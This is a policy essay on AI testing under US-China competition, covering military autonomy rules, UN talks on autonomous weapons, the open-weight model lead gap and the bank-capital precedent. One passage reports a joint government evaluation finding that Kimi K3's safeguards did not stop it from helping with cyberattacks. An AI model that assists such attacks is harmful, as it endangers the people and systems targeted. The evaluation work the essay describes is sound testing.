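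Each side also has a reason to care how its rival tests. An autonomous boat that misread a patrol in the South China Sea could open fire, and the other side would have to guess whether a commander had intended it. The boat's operators could not call it back if they had lost contact with it. Horowitz and Scharre point out that a human crew can follow a broad instruction, such as to defend the country's claims without starting a war. A machine follows its programming even when doing so no longer makes sense.

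But better testing also makes a rival's weapons more effective. Suppose, again for illustration, that testing cuts the yearly chance of an accidental clash with State B's drones from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, and that a clash would do State A 1,000 units of harm. B's testing spares A an average of 15 units a year. Suppose also that B's more reliable drones would do A an extra 500 units of harm in a deliberate war. If the yearly chance of such a war is 1 percent, the better drones add an average of 5 units a year, and A still benefits from the testing. If the chance is above 3 percent, A is better off when B's drones stay unreliable.

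Imbrie and Kania describe this trade-off in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (2019), a CSET policy brief. Cooperation on safety can prevent accidents and miscalculation, but it may help a competitor field AI weapons sooner. The states with the least reason to cooperate are those that expect to fight each other soon, although they may also be the most likely to have an accident.

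Some military norms have lasted without an enforcer. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated dangerous maneuvers by their ships and set up regular consultations. India and China clashed on their disputed border in 2020 despite several agreements, but both sides generally kept their agreement not to use firearms, which probably kept the death toll down.

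Submarine warfare is the discouraging precedent. In the First World War, submarines could not obey the old rules on attacking ships without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, so the rules collapsed. Required testing would be a much smaller burden on an army in peacetime. But an army that might lose a war could see a six-month delay to test its new drones as just as dangerous as surfacing was for submarines.

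### What the proposals would have rivals share

Horowitz and Scharre discuss confidence-building measures, which require less of states than arms control because each side keeps its weapons. They present these measures as ideas to examine, without endorsing any. Four of the measures concern testing or safety research.

| Measure | What a state would share | What rivals would learn | Why a state might refuse |
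|---|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Its leaders' support for strong testing | That senior officials take testing seriously | It may fear discouraging experiments |
| Openness about procedures | How it organizes testing and approval | How to organize better tests of their own | Rivals could field more effective weapons |
| Common standards | Its views on what makes a good test | Which methods other states trust | Rivals' weapons could become more reliable |
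| Joint civilian research | Scientific findings on AI safety | New ways to make AI reliable | Rivals could use the findings in weapons |

Public statements are easy to make, so they are weak evidence of what a military does. Horowitz and Scharre think they are more credible when a state also invests heavily in its testing institutions. Rivals could look at budgets and staff numbers, which are harder to fake than a speech, at least in countries that publish them.

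Openness about procedures has a precedent. The United States urges other countries to conduct strict legal reviews of new weapons, but it doesn't share its own reviews of particular weapons. It could treat testing the same way. A rival might learn that every drone has to go through trials against jamming before an independent office approves it, without learning how any drone performed. That would somewhat reassure the rival, with little military disadvantage to the United States, as long as the rival believed that the office could reject a drone.

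Horowitz and Scharre concede that common standards would be "not enforceable or verifiable," but they still see a use for them among like-minded states. Allies that fight together have good reasons to want compatible tests. However, a standard shared only by allies does not reassure the states they are racing against.

Joint civilian research looks like the least threatening form of cooperation, and the precedent is the Apollo–Soyuz mission of 1975, in which American and Soviet crews met in orbit. But AI research is harder to keep separate from weapons than that mission was. A method that warns a hospital when its AI system faces unfamiliar data would also help a missile detect when it was about to select the wrong target.

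Imbrie and Kania want the United States to consider safety measures with both China and Russia that would correct misperceptions, make policies and capabilities more transparent, and guard against unintended escalation. Their brief also mentions Poseidon, an underwater drone that Russia reportedly planned to deploy by 2027 with a nuclear warhead and autonomous navigation. Any serious exchange about testing Poseidon would have to cover how it behaves when out of contact with its operators, which is presumably among the things Russia least wants to reveal.

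#### Agreeing on behavior instead of tests

States could also agree on how autonomous systems should behave near one another. Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement," modeled on the 1972 agreement for ships. States might share information about planned deployments in disputed areas and set up a hotline for incidents. A rival can see whether a drone keeps its distance, even though it can't inspect the drone's code from outside.

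Such an agreement would encourage testing indirectly, because a state that tested badly would break the rules more often where its rival could see. It would not help with systems that outsiders cannot observe, such as software that recommends targets or warns of an attack. Similar agreements also have a mixed record. The United States and China signed agreements on air and naval encounters in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued.

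In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's army, called for confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI, citing the 1972 agreement. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was an agreement between the two main rivals, but it set no testing requirement. Horowitz and Scharre had observed that states would probably sign such a pledge only if it matched what they already did.

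### What states have promised about testing

The most detailed public commitment is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which the United States imposed on itself in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires "rigorous" verification of hardware and software, followed by realistic testing. The tests must give enough confidence that a weapon will work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" and will complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. After the software changes, testers must check that critical safety features still work.

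These clauses are fairly specific about test conditions. A drone that has flown only on a clear day over an empty range, with nobody trying to fool it, has not met them. The directive also handles software updates better than most civilian laws do. But it doesn't set a failure rate, a number of trials or a minimum testing time. It also lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior-level review of a new autonomous weapon in cases of urgent military need, which is when a race would put the most pressure on testing.

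The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023) extends the idea to other countries in weaker terms. States that endorse it agree that military AI should undergo "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" within well-defined uses and throughout its life. For systems that keep learning, they should ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. The declaration gives nobody the authority to overrule an army that tests a new drone swarm for a single day and calls that appropriate.

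Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, most of them American allies or partners. China, Russia and India had not. The endorsers have therefore mostly promised careful testing to countries they don't expect to fight. That has some value, since an ally's faulty drone can kill friendly troops, but it doesn't reassure the United States and China about each other.

A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) came closer to including both rivals. China and the United States both endorsed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States and about 60 other countries endorsed a more concrete "Blueprint for Action," but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed the final document, and neither China nor the United States was among them.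 Changes of government explain part of this decline, but it is a bad sign for the hope that vague principles will gradually become duties.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule.

By 2023 the convention's expert group had concluded that states should limit these weapons' targets and the length and scope of their operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Such limits also make testing easier, because a system that attacks only warships in a marked stretch of open sea for one hour will meet far fewer situations than one that patrols a city for a week.

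The draft rules recommended testing but did not require it. GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026), the group's working draft, listed steps that states "should" take before deploying a weapon and throughout its life, including a legal review of whether its use would break international law. A few participants objected that legal reviews, testing and training should be obligations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, asked the group to make the section's requirements the basis for legal rules.

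The text the group adopted in September 2026 was weaker. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text dropped all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also dropped references to design and development, the stages when problems are cheapest to fix. Under this text, a state could claim to have tested a weapon without showing that it was reliable or predictable.

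Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Yet the American military adopted principles in 2020 that require its AI systems to be reliable and traceable. Both countries prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and the United States wanted flexibility even in a non-binding text, according to *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The United States may therefore object less to testing than to letting other states judge how it tests.

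The group's definition of an autonomous weapon also makes testing harder. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can find and kill a target without an operator's intervention. Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a network, one sensor may detect a target, another part may confirm it and a third may attack it, and these roles can change with the circumstances. With ten sensors, five targeting programs and four types of weapon, there would be 200 possible combinations of one of each, and testers would learn little about the other 199 by testing one.

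Even this text worried some governments. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey insisted that nobody should read it as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Most militaries would probably also object to sharing these, which rules out the most direct way for one state to check another's software.

At the convention's review conference in November, around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The compromise gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement."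 The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called it a missed opportunity.

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. Such a ban would come closer to setting a pass mark than any other current proposal, because a state accused of breaking it would need test results to defend itself. States would first have to agree on how much unpredictability to allow. A binding duty to test is still possible by 2028, but the governments that have just refused to negotiate a treaty would have to consent to it.

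The countries in favor could also write a treaty among themselves outside the convention, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In October, 163 states backed negotiations in a vote of the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which suggests that many would join. Such a treaty could require strict tests because no holdout could veto them. But if the major military powers stayed out, it would bind only the armies least involved in the race.

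### The American push for speed

While the talks continued, the United States made several changes that affect its own testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees realistic trials of major weapons to cut its staff from 94 to 46. The armed services still run their own tests, and Hegseth argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. But the office is independent of the people who build and buy the weapons, so it is well placed to notice when a program skips tests, as the V-22 program did.

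In April 2026 the US military revised its doctrine on choosing targets without announcing it, according to a Russian summary on Mail.ru of a *Bloomberg* report. The doctrine says that the speed of future combat and adversaries' progress in AI may require American forces to adopt fully autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human control. This is unusually direct evidence that concern about rivals influences American military policy, though the doctrine uses that concern to justify more autonomy, not less testing.

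#### The June 2026 memorandum

On June 5 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* (2026) reports that it also requires them to test AI systems for security and reliability. The systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable." The agencies still have to decide which tests would show that a system meets these requirements.

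The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered yearly reviews after that. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 testing clauses are presumably still in force. The revision could strengthen them, for instance by setting requirements for models that change after deployment. It could also widen the waiver. Yearly reviews would help the rules keep up with the technology, but would make them less useful to a rival, who could not count on them lasting beyond the next review.

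NSPM-11 also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that earlier in 2026 Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons, while Hegseth insisted that the military be allowed any use the Pentagon considered lawful. There is a good argument that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how to fight. But a developer often knows a model's weaknesses best, and one that fears losing its contracts may hesitate to say the model isn't ready.

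#### Faster approvals and a new command

A memo Hegseth signed on September 28 speeds up approval of counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. They must use test results that another service or agency has already accepted, and they may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Where tests suggest a low or manageable risk, they can give temporary approval while the paperwork continues. Hegseth reissued the memo in November as a corrected copy, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

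Most of this removes duplication rather than cutting tests. A base under attack by drones also can't wait months for a second office to repeat the first office's work. The danger is in deciding what counts as the same use. A system that performed well in a desert might confuse a drone with a small civilian aircraft near an airport, and an officer under orders to avoid delay has a reason to call both the same use.

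Two days later Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply drones and robots across the military. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. He has a strong argument in Ukraine, where drones cause an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties. The command is due to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027, according to a memo described in Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo's main deadlines cover career fields, new purchasing powers and the choice of a commander, but not testing.

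A single command could improve testing by putting the military's scattered drone programs under one set of procedures. But it could also weaken testing, because the officers responsible for fielding drones quickly might gain influence over who decides whether the drones are ready. Congress has to authorize the command, so it could require an independent tester who reports to someone outside the command.

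At least one recent change favors caution over speed. Since September 8 the Pentagon has required its software teams to treat code written by AI as unverified, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The code must go through the same kind of security testing as human-written code, and a person must approve any change that affects safety. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to write or test the software. These records would help investigators trace a failure.

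#### What is known of Chinese testing

China does not appear to have published an equivalent of Directive 3000.09. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it urged states to make the technology safer, more reliable and more controllable, and to keep weapons under human control, but it proposed no specific tests. The pass mark in China's civilian standard for generative AI applies to services offered to the public, not to weapons.

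The Chinese military may well have detailed internal testing rules, since it also wants weapons that work, but secret rules can't reassure a rival. American planners who know nothing about Chinese tests may assume that China is moving fast and skipping steps. Chinese planners can read about the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office and reach the same conclusion about the United States.

### How could a rival check?

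Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't look at the outside of a drone and tell how thoroughly its software was tested. Much of that testing can take place in simulation, on ordinary computers inside a secure building, where satellites can't observe it. A state could skip the tests or ignore their results without leaving any visible trace.

Sharing test results would show a rival that the tests were honest, but the more candid the results, the more they would help an enemy. If the United States disclosed that a drone misidentified 30 percent of its targets in fog, China would also learn to attack in fog. Stating only that the drone had passed would reveal much less, but the rival would have to trust whoever graded the test.

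States can reassure rivals without revealing full test results, mainly by sharing their methods, declaring their procedures and letting rivals watch demonstrations. Scharre similarly proposed that states show one another how they test.

| Approach | What it can show | What it can't show | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared methods | That a state knows how to test well | Whether it does | Endorse the methods and ignore them |
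| Declared procedures | Who must approve a weapon, and on what evidence | How any weapon performed | Grant secret waivers |
| Observed demonstrations | How one version behaved on one day | How it behaves elsewhere or after an update | Prepare a special version |

A few successful demonstrations prove little, even though demonstrations look the most convincing. If a weapon fails once in 100 runs on average, observers who watch 20 runs have an 82 percent chance of seeing no failure. They would need to see about 300 runs without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below 1 percent. Even then, the result would apply only to the conditions tested. Horowitz and Scharre warn that AI systems can do well in a laboratory and fail dramatically when the environment changes.

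Observers could also use a demonstration to measure a drone's range and speed and perhaps work out how to fool its sensors. The host would therefore probably agree to show only older systems or simple safety features, such as a drone's automatic return to base after it loses contact with its operators. Demonstrating that feature would still be useful, because a drone that can't be recalled is one of the likelier causes of an unintended clash.

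Software updates weaken all three approaches. An army at war may have to change its drones' software within days to overcome new jamming, so the version in use is no longer the one that passed the test. A state could publish a digital fingerprint of the software it had tested, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the program, without revealing the program itself. But a rival would need access to the weapons in service to compare fingerprints, and a mismatch would show only that the software had changed, not whether anyone had tested it again.

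The most practical first step is for militaries to declare how they test AI. These declarations reveal few weaknesses, remain valid when the software changes, and give outsiders something to compare with budgets, staffing and accidents. The exchange would be uneven, because American laws, budgets and leaks make it fairly easy to discover that the Pentagon has ignored its own rules, while a Chinese declaration would be much harder to check. Horowitz and Scharre worry that democracies are often more likely to comply with codes of conduct and so have more to lose if a rival cheats.

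China could narrow that gap by publishing its own version of Directive 3000.09, and the United States could make it easier for China to agree by publishing the revised directive with its testing clauses intact. Neither step requires a treaty or an inspector. After an accident, each side could ask the other which of its declared tests the system had passed and what it had changed since, and even an evasive answer would be informative.

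## What happens when a competitor stays outside the standard?

A developer that has to test its models while its rival doesn't can lose a great deal, whereas a state loses little by declaring how it tests weapons, even if its rival declares nothing. In the earlier example of a market worth 100, two companies that both skip testing earn 40 each. A law that makes both test raises Company A's earnings to 45, but if the law covers only A, A earns 15 and Company B earns 70. A standard that doesn't cover every competitor can therefore leave the companies that test worse off than if there were no standard.

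The public still gains something, because a fifth of sales now go to a tested model. But A would be 25 better off without the rule, so it has a strong reason to move abroad or lobby for repeal. If it succeeds, the public loses that gain.

### When a lead makes up for the delay

A company with a lead can absorb some of the time lost to testing, just as it can when a rival refuses to join a voluntary agreement. If testing takes a month, a company four months ahead keeps most of its lead, but a company two weeks ahead falls behind its rival.

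The delay can also build up. If A's engineers have to wait for the test results before they start on the next model, A loses another month with every model, and a four-month lead is gone after four models.

In the race model from "Racing to the Precipice" (Armstrong et al.), a minimum standard that binds only the leader can make disaster more likely. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader settles at a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. If a rule requires the leader alone to reach 0.5, the runner-up can win with a safety level just below 0.3. The runner-up prefers this because an almost 30 percent chance of its own success, worth 1, is better than a 50 percent chance of the leader's success, worth 0.5. The runner-up therefore wins, and the chance of disaster rises to about 70 percent.

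A rule that required 0.4 or less would have done no harm, since the leader was already at 0.4. A rule that required more than 0.6 would have made the winner safer than before, but the outsider would still have won. A country that can't bind its developers' closest rivals therefore has to consider how much testing its own developers can do without losing their lead.

### How long is the lead?

The best available figures compare open-weight models with closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI was three months.

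The gap may be longer for cyberattacks. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cyber gap at six to seven months in October 2026. The two groups used different tests and their ranges overlap, so these figures can't show whether the gap grew again after July.

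Ordinary benchmarks could also make open models look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a four-month gap could be nearly eight months. But the post also mentions a possible bias in the other direction, because private testers often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting can lower the scores.

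The table compares four testing or waiting periods with a gap of four months and a gap of seven.

| Period | Share of a 4-month gap | Share of a 7-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days (Warner's bill) | 17% | 10% |
| 30 days (the longest review under the June 2026 order) | 25% | 14% |
| 60 to 90 days (Amodei's proposed wait) | 49 to 74% | 28 to 42% |
| Six months (Company A) | 150% | 86% |

On either estimate, the leading closed developer would still be well ahead of open models after a wait of three or four weeks. A six-month wait would use up most or all of that lead. Amodei's wait applies to internal use, so it would mainly delay the next model.

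These figures describe the best closed model. By Epoch AI's May estimate, a closed developer three months behind the leader is only about a month ahead of open models, and it might lose that lead by testing for 30 days.

### Who can stay outside?

#### Foreign developers

A foreign company that sells its models in a regulated market has to follow that market's rules, so it stays outside the standard only if it sells elsewhere. The gap between open and closed models is a rough guide to the American lead over China, because Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek make many of the strongest open models. In Epoch AI's May data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4. The gap could mislead because a Chinese company could have a better model that it hasn't released.

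#### Developers below the legal thresholds

A capable model can fall below a computing threshold if its developer trained it efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 calculations. That is little more than half the European Union's threshold and about a seventeenth of California's. The model still scored 148.2, close to the 150.0 of GPT-5, which took roughly 11 times as much computing power. Epoch AI labels the computing figure for GPT-5 speculative, but if it is right, even GPT-5 was below California's threshold.

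A rule based on computing power will therefore miss a growing number of capable models as training becomes more efficient, unless legislators keep lowering the threshold. Europe's AI Office can help by adding individual models to its list, but only once it notices them.

#### Publishers of open-weight models

A government can require a company in its territory to test an open-weight model before publishing it, but it can't require this of a company abroad. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that no developer can enforce safeguards on a model once its weights are public, so testing after release comes too late to fix any problem it finds.

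An untested open model also limits what testing closed models can achieve. Suppose tests lead OpenAI to block a dangerous kind of cyberattack in its newest model. If an open model can carry out the same attack six months later, the safeguards have delayed the danger by six months. The delay still helps, because software companies can use it to find and fix the flaws that attackers would exploit. They have less time as the gap between open and closed models narrows, a concern that The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* attributes to AISI.

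#### Companies that release nothing

A rule on releases also misses companies that keep their best models for their own use, and outsiders may not know that such a company has overtaken its rivals. For example, Epoch AI's data include an unreleased Google DeepMind system for mathematics but no score for it on the general index.

The estimates of the gap have the same weakness, because they compare only models that outsiders have been able to test. Even a minimum standard for internal use would affect these companies only if the government could find out who is training large models, for instance from reports by companies that rent out computing power.

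### Bringing outsiders in

The European Union's AI rules apply to companies that sell there, wherever they are based. This can change an outsider's incentives if the market is large enough. In the earlier example, Company B has sales of 80 and gains 25 by skipping tests while A tests. If a third of those sales come from a territory that would shut B out for skipping them, B would lose about 27, so it does slightly better by testing.

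That calculation fails if B can sell a tested model in the strict territory and launch an untested one everywhere else. It also fails for a company that gives its model away or keeps it for internal use, since the company has few sales to lose. A government could require cloud providers to host only tested open models. This would keep untested ones away from most businesses, but criminals could still run them on their own machines.

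Mutual recognition of test results would make it easier for developers to comply in several countries. If the United States and the EU each required 30 days of government testing, one after the other, a developer would wait 60 days to sell in both. If each accepted the other's results, the developer would wait 30. But developers would then choose the more lenient testers, and the two governments could compete to attract developers. Recognition is safe only if both governments first agree on the minimum a test must include.

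#### Joint testing by governments

Government institutes can learn what to include in a testing standard by testing a model together. In July 2026, the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly evaluated Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released on July 16 with plans to publish its weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the model performed significantly below the most recent frontier models with strong cyber skills.

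ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did better than the earlier Chinese model GLM-5.2, but that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

The exercise shows that governments can examine an outsider's model within days of its release, without waiting for the developer's home country to join an agreement. But neither institute could make Moonshot add safeguards or delay publishing the weights. They could only warn people who might have to defend against the model.

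#### A treaty or a club

A treaty could require governments to mandate tests at home, but each would want to check that the others were enforcing it. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that traditional arms control works poorly for AI. Military and civilian AI are often the same technology, so inspectors would have to see a country's military and commercial secrets.

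Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would set standards and reward members with government contracts and access to profitable markets. Their standards would mainly make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, but a similar club could use the same rewards to promote testing. In another chapter, Miles Brundage also wants baseline standards with verification and incentives. Such a club would have the most influence over companies that want to sell to its members, and the least over a developer whose government has told it to do without those customers.

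### The precedent of bank capital

Bank regulators faced a similar problem in the 1980s. A bank's capital is, roughly, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. More capital makes a bank safer, but banks usually find it more expensive than borrowed money. A bank that holds more capital than its rivals has to charge more for loans or accept lower profits, much as a careful AI developer has to accept a later launch.

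The Latin American debt crisis, which began in 1982, revealed how little capital large American banks had. In 1983 Congress told regulators to strengthen capital standards and to seek similar standards abroad. American banks complained that they were losing business to foreign banks, especially Japanese ones, that held less capital and could lend more cheaply.

International talks on bank capital moved slowly until January 1987, when American and British regulators announced a joint proposal. Large banks everywhere wanted to do business in New York and London, so other governments risked having their banks held to a standard they had not helped to write. In July 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from 12 countries, agreed on a common minimum. By the end of 1992, international banks would need capital worth at least 8 percent of their risk-adjusted assets.

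The adjustment depended on the type of loan. A bank needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of loans to companies, $4 million for the same amount of home mortgages, and none for loans to the governments of most rich countries.

The average capital ratio at major banks in the participating countries rose from 9.3 percent in 1988 to 11.2 percent in 1996, according to *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (1999), by a working group of the Basel Committee. The accord probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because investors and national regulators were also pressing banks to hold more capital. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the accord, although the committee had no legal power over any of them.

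Banks soon found ways to meet the standard without becoming as safe as it implied:

- A loan to a weak company required no more capital than a loan to a strong one, so banks could earn more by making riskier loans.
- Promises to lend for up to a year required no capital, so banks offered credit lines that lasted 364 days.
- Banks moved loans off their books by packaging them into securities, while often keeping much of the risk.

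Governments also bargained for exceptions. Japan's banks could count 45 percent of the unrealized gains on their shareholdings as capital, and much of that capital was lost when Japanese share prices collapsed after 1989. The Basel Committee rewrote the rules in 2004 and again after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments had to rescue banks that had reported more than the minimum capital.

An AI agreement could begin in the same way, with two large markets setting a standard that outsiders can't easily ignore. Developers would probably try to avoid it as the banks did, for instance by training a model with slightly less computing power than the threshold. An AI standard would be harder to enforce, because a bank's capital appears in its audited accounts, while no single number shows how well a company has tested a model. Foreign banks also had a great deal to lose if New York and London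 shut them out, whereas a Chinese developer that publishes its models for free has less to lose in the United States.

### Would American rules hand the lead to China?

American officials often say the United States must not lose the AI race with China. President Trump said in November that "whoever wins SI wins," as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. His administration calls AI "SI," for "super intelligence." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. He also considers American models the best defense against cyberattacks that use Chinese ones.

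The risk that a competitor outside the standard takes the lead is a serious objection to a long testing period. If a law delayed every American release by three months while Chinese companies kept their pace, a four-month American lead would shrink to one month. A delay of more than four months would put Chinese companies in front. The most capable models would then come from developers whose government tests chatbots for forbidden content but not for help with weapons. Americans might have safer models of their own, but they would still face attacks from people using the stronger Chinese ones.

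One reply is that testing is cheap. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, put the cost of a high-quality set of tests at about $235,000, or 0.12 percent of the estimated $191 million that Google spent on training its Gemini model. Her figure is old, and tests of AI agents on long tasks probably cost more, but even a price ten times higher would be only 1.2 percent of that training budget. Wilson worked for the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Her reply addresses money, but the stronger objection is about time, because a company could spend very little on tests and still lose three months.

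Her point about the military is better. Security agencies can get a model from its developer before the public does, so a rule on public releases wouldn't have to delay them. If the testing standard also covered internal use, Congress would have to decide whether agencies could use a model before its testing was complete.

Access to chips may also affect the US lead more than a few weeks of testing would. Days before Trump met Xi Jinping in November, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's view that China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry. He has a reason to make the administration's policy look successful, but if he is right, the United States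 could test for 30 days without losing its lead.

Trump administration officials and American AI companies also accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of American ones. Beijing calls the accusation groundless. If the accusation is true, delaying an American release for testing would also delay the Chinese models that copy it, so the American lead would shrink by less than the testing period. Officials who make this accusation therefore weaken the case that testing would hand the lead to China.

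The objection is weak against a wait of three or four weeks, which would use up at most a quarter of even a four-month lead, but strong against a six-month wait unless China adopts a similar rule. China's foreign ministry has dismissed American calls to pace AI development as "fear-mongering," so the United States can't count on China to slow down in return.

### What the US–China dialogue has agreed

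The U.S. and Chinese governments have at least started to talk about AI. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on its risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and neither quoted passage mentions testing. The passages are nearly identical apart from the dialogue's name, which is "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in the White House version and "AI Dialogue" in China's. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026," and China promised it "in November 2026."

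In November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release," according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The exchange would give each country a better idea of what a good test looks like, but it would not oblige either to run one.

It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, and that the Chinese summary promised more cooperation on it. But as of early December, there appears to be no public account of a separate meeting of the dialogue. The governments may count the Shenzhen conversation as the exchange, or officials may have met privately.

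According to Bessent, the most specific result from Shenzhen was the leaders' agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and of working with Xi on "moderate regulations for safety purposes," but gave no details.

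A global treaty looks much less likely than a bilateral arrangement. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation," while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China still wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, as its foreign ministry said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

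Even the incident channel depends on domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow, partly because China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

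Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. To go beyond exchanging advice, their governments could test an open-weight model together, as the American and British institutes did with Kimi K3. Its weights would already be public, so neither country would have to reveal a secret model. If their testers disagreed about how dangerous it was, they could work out why before any release depended on the answer.
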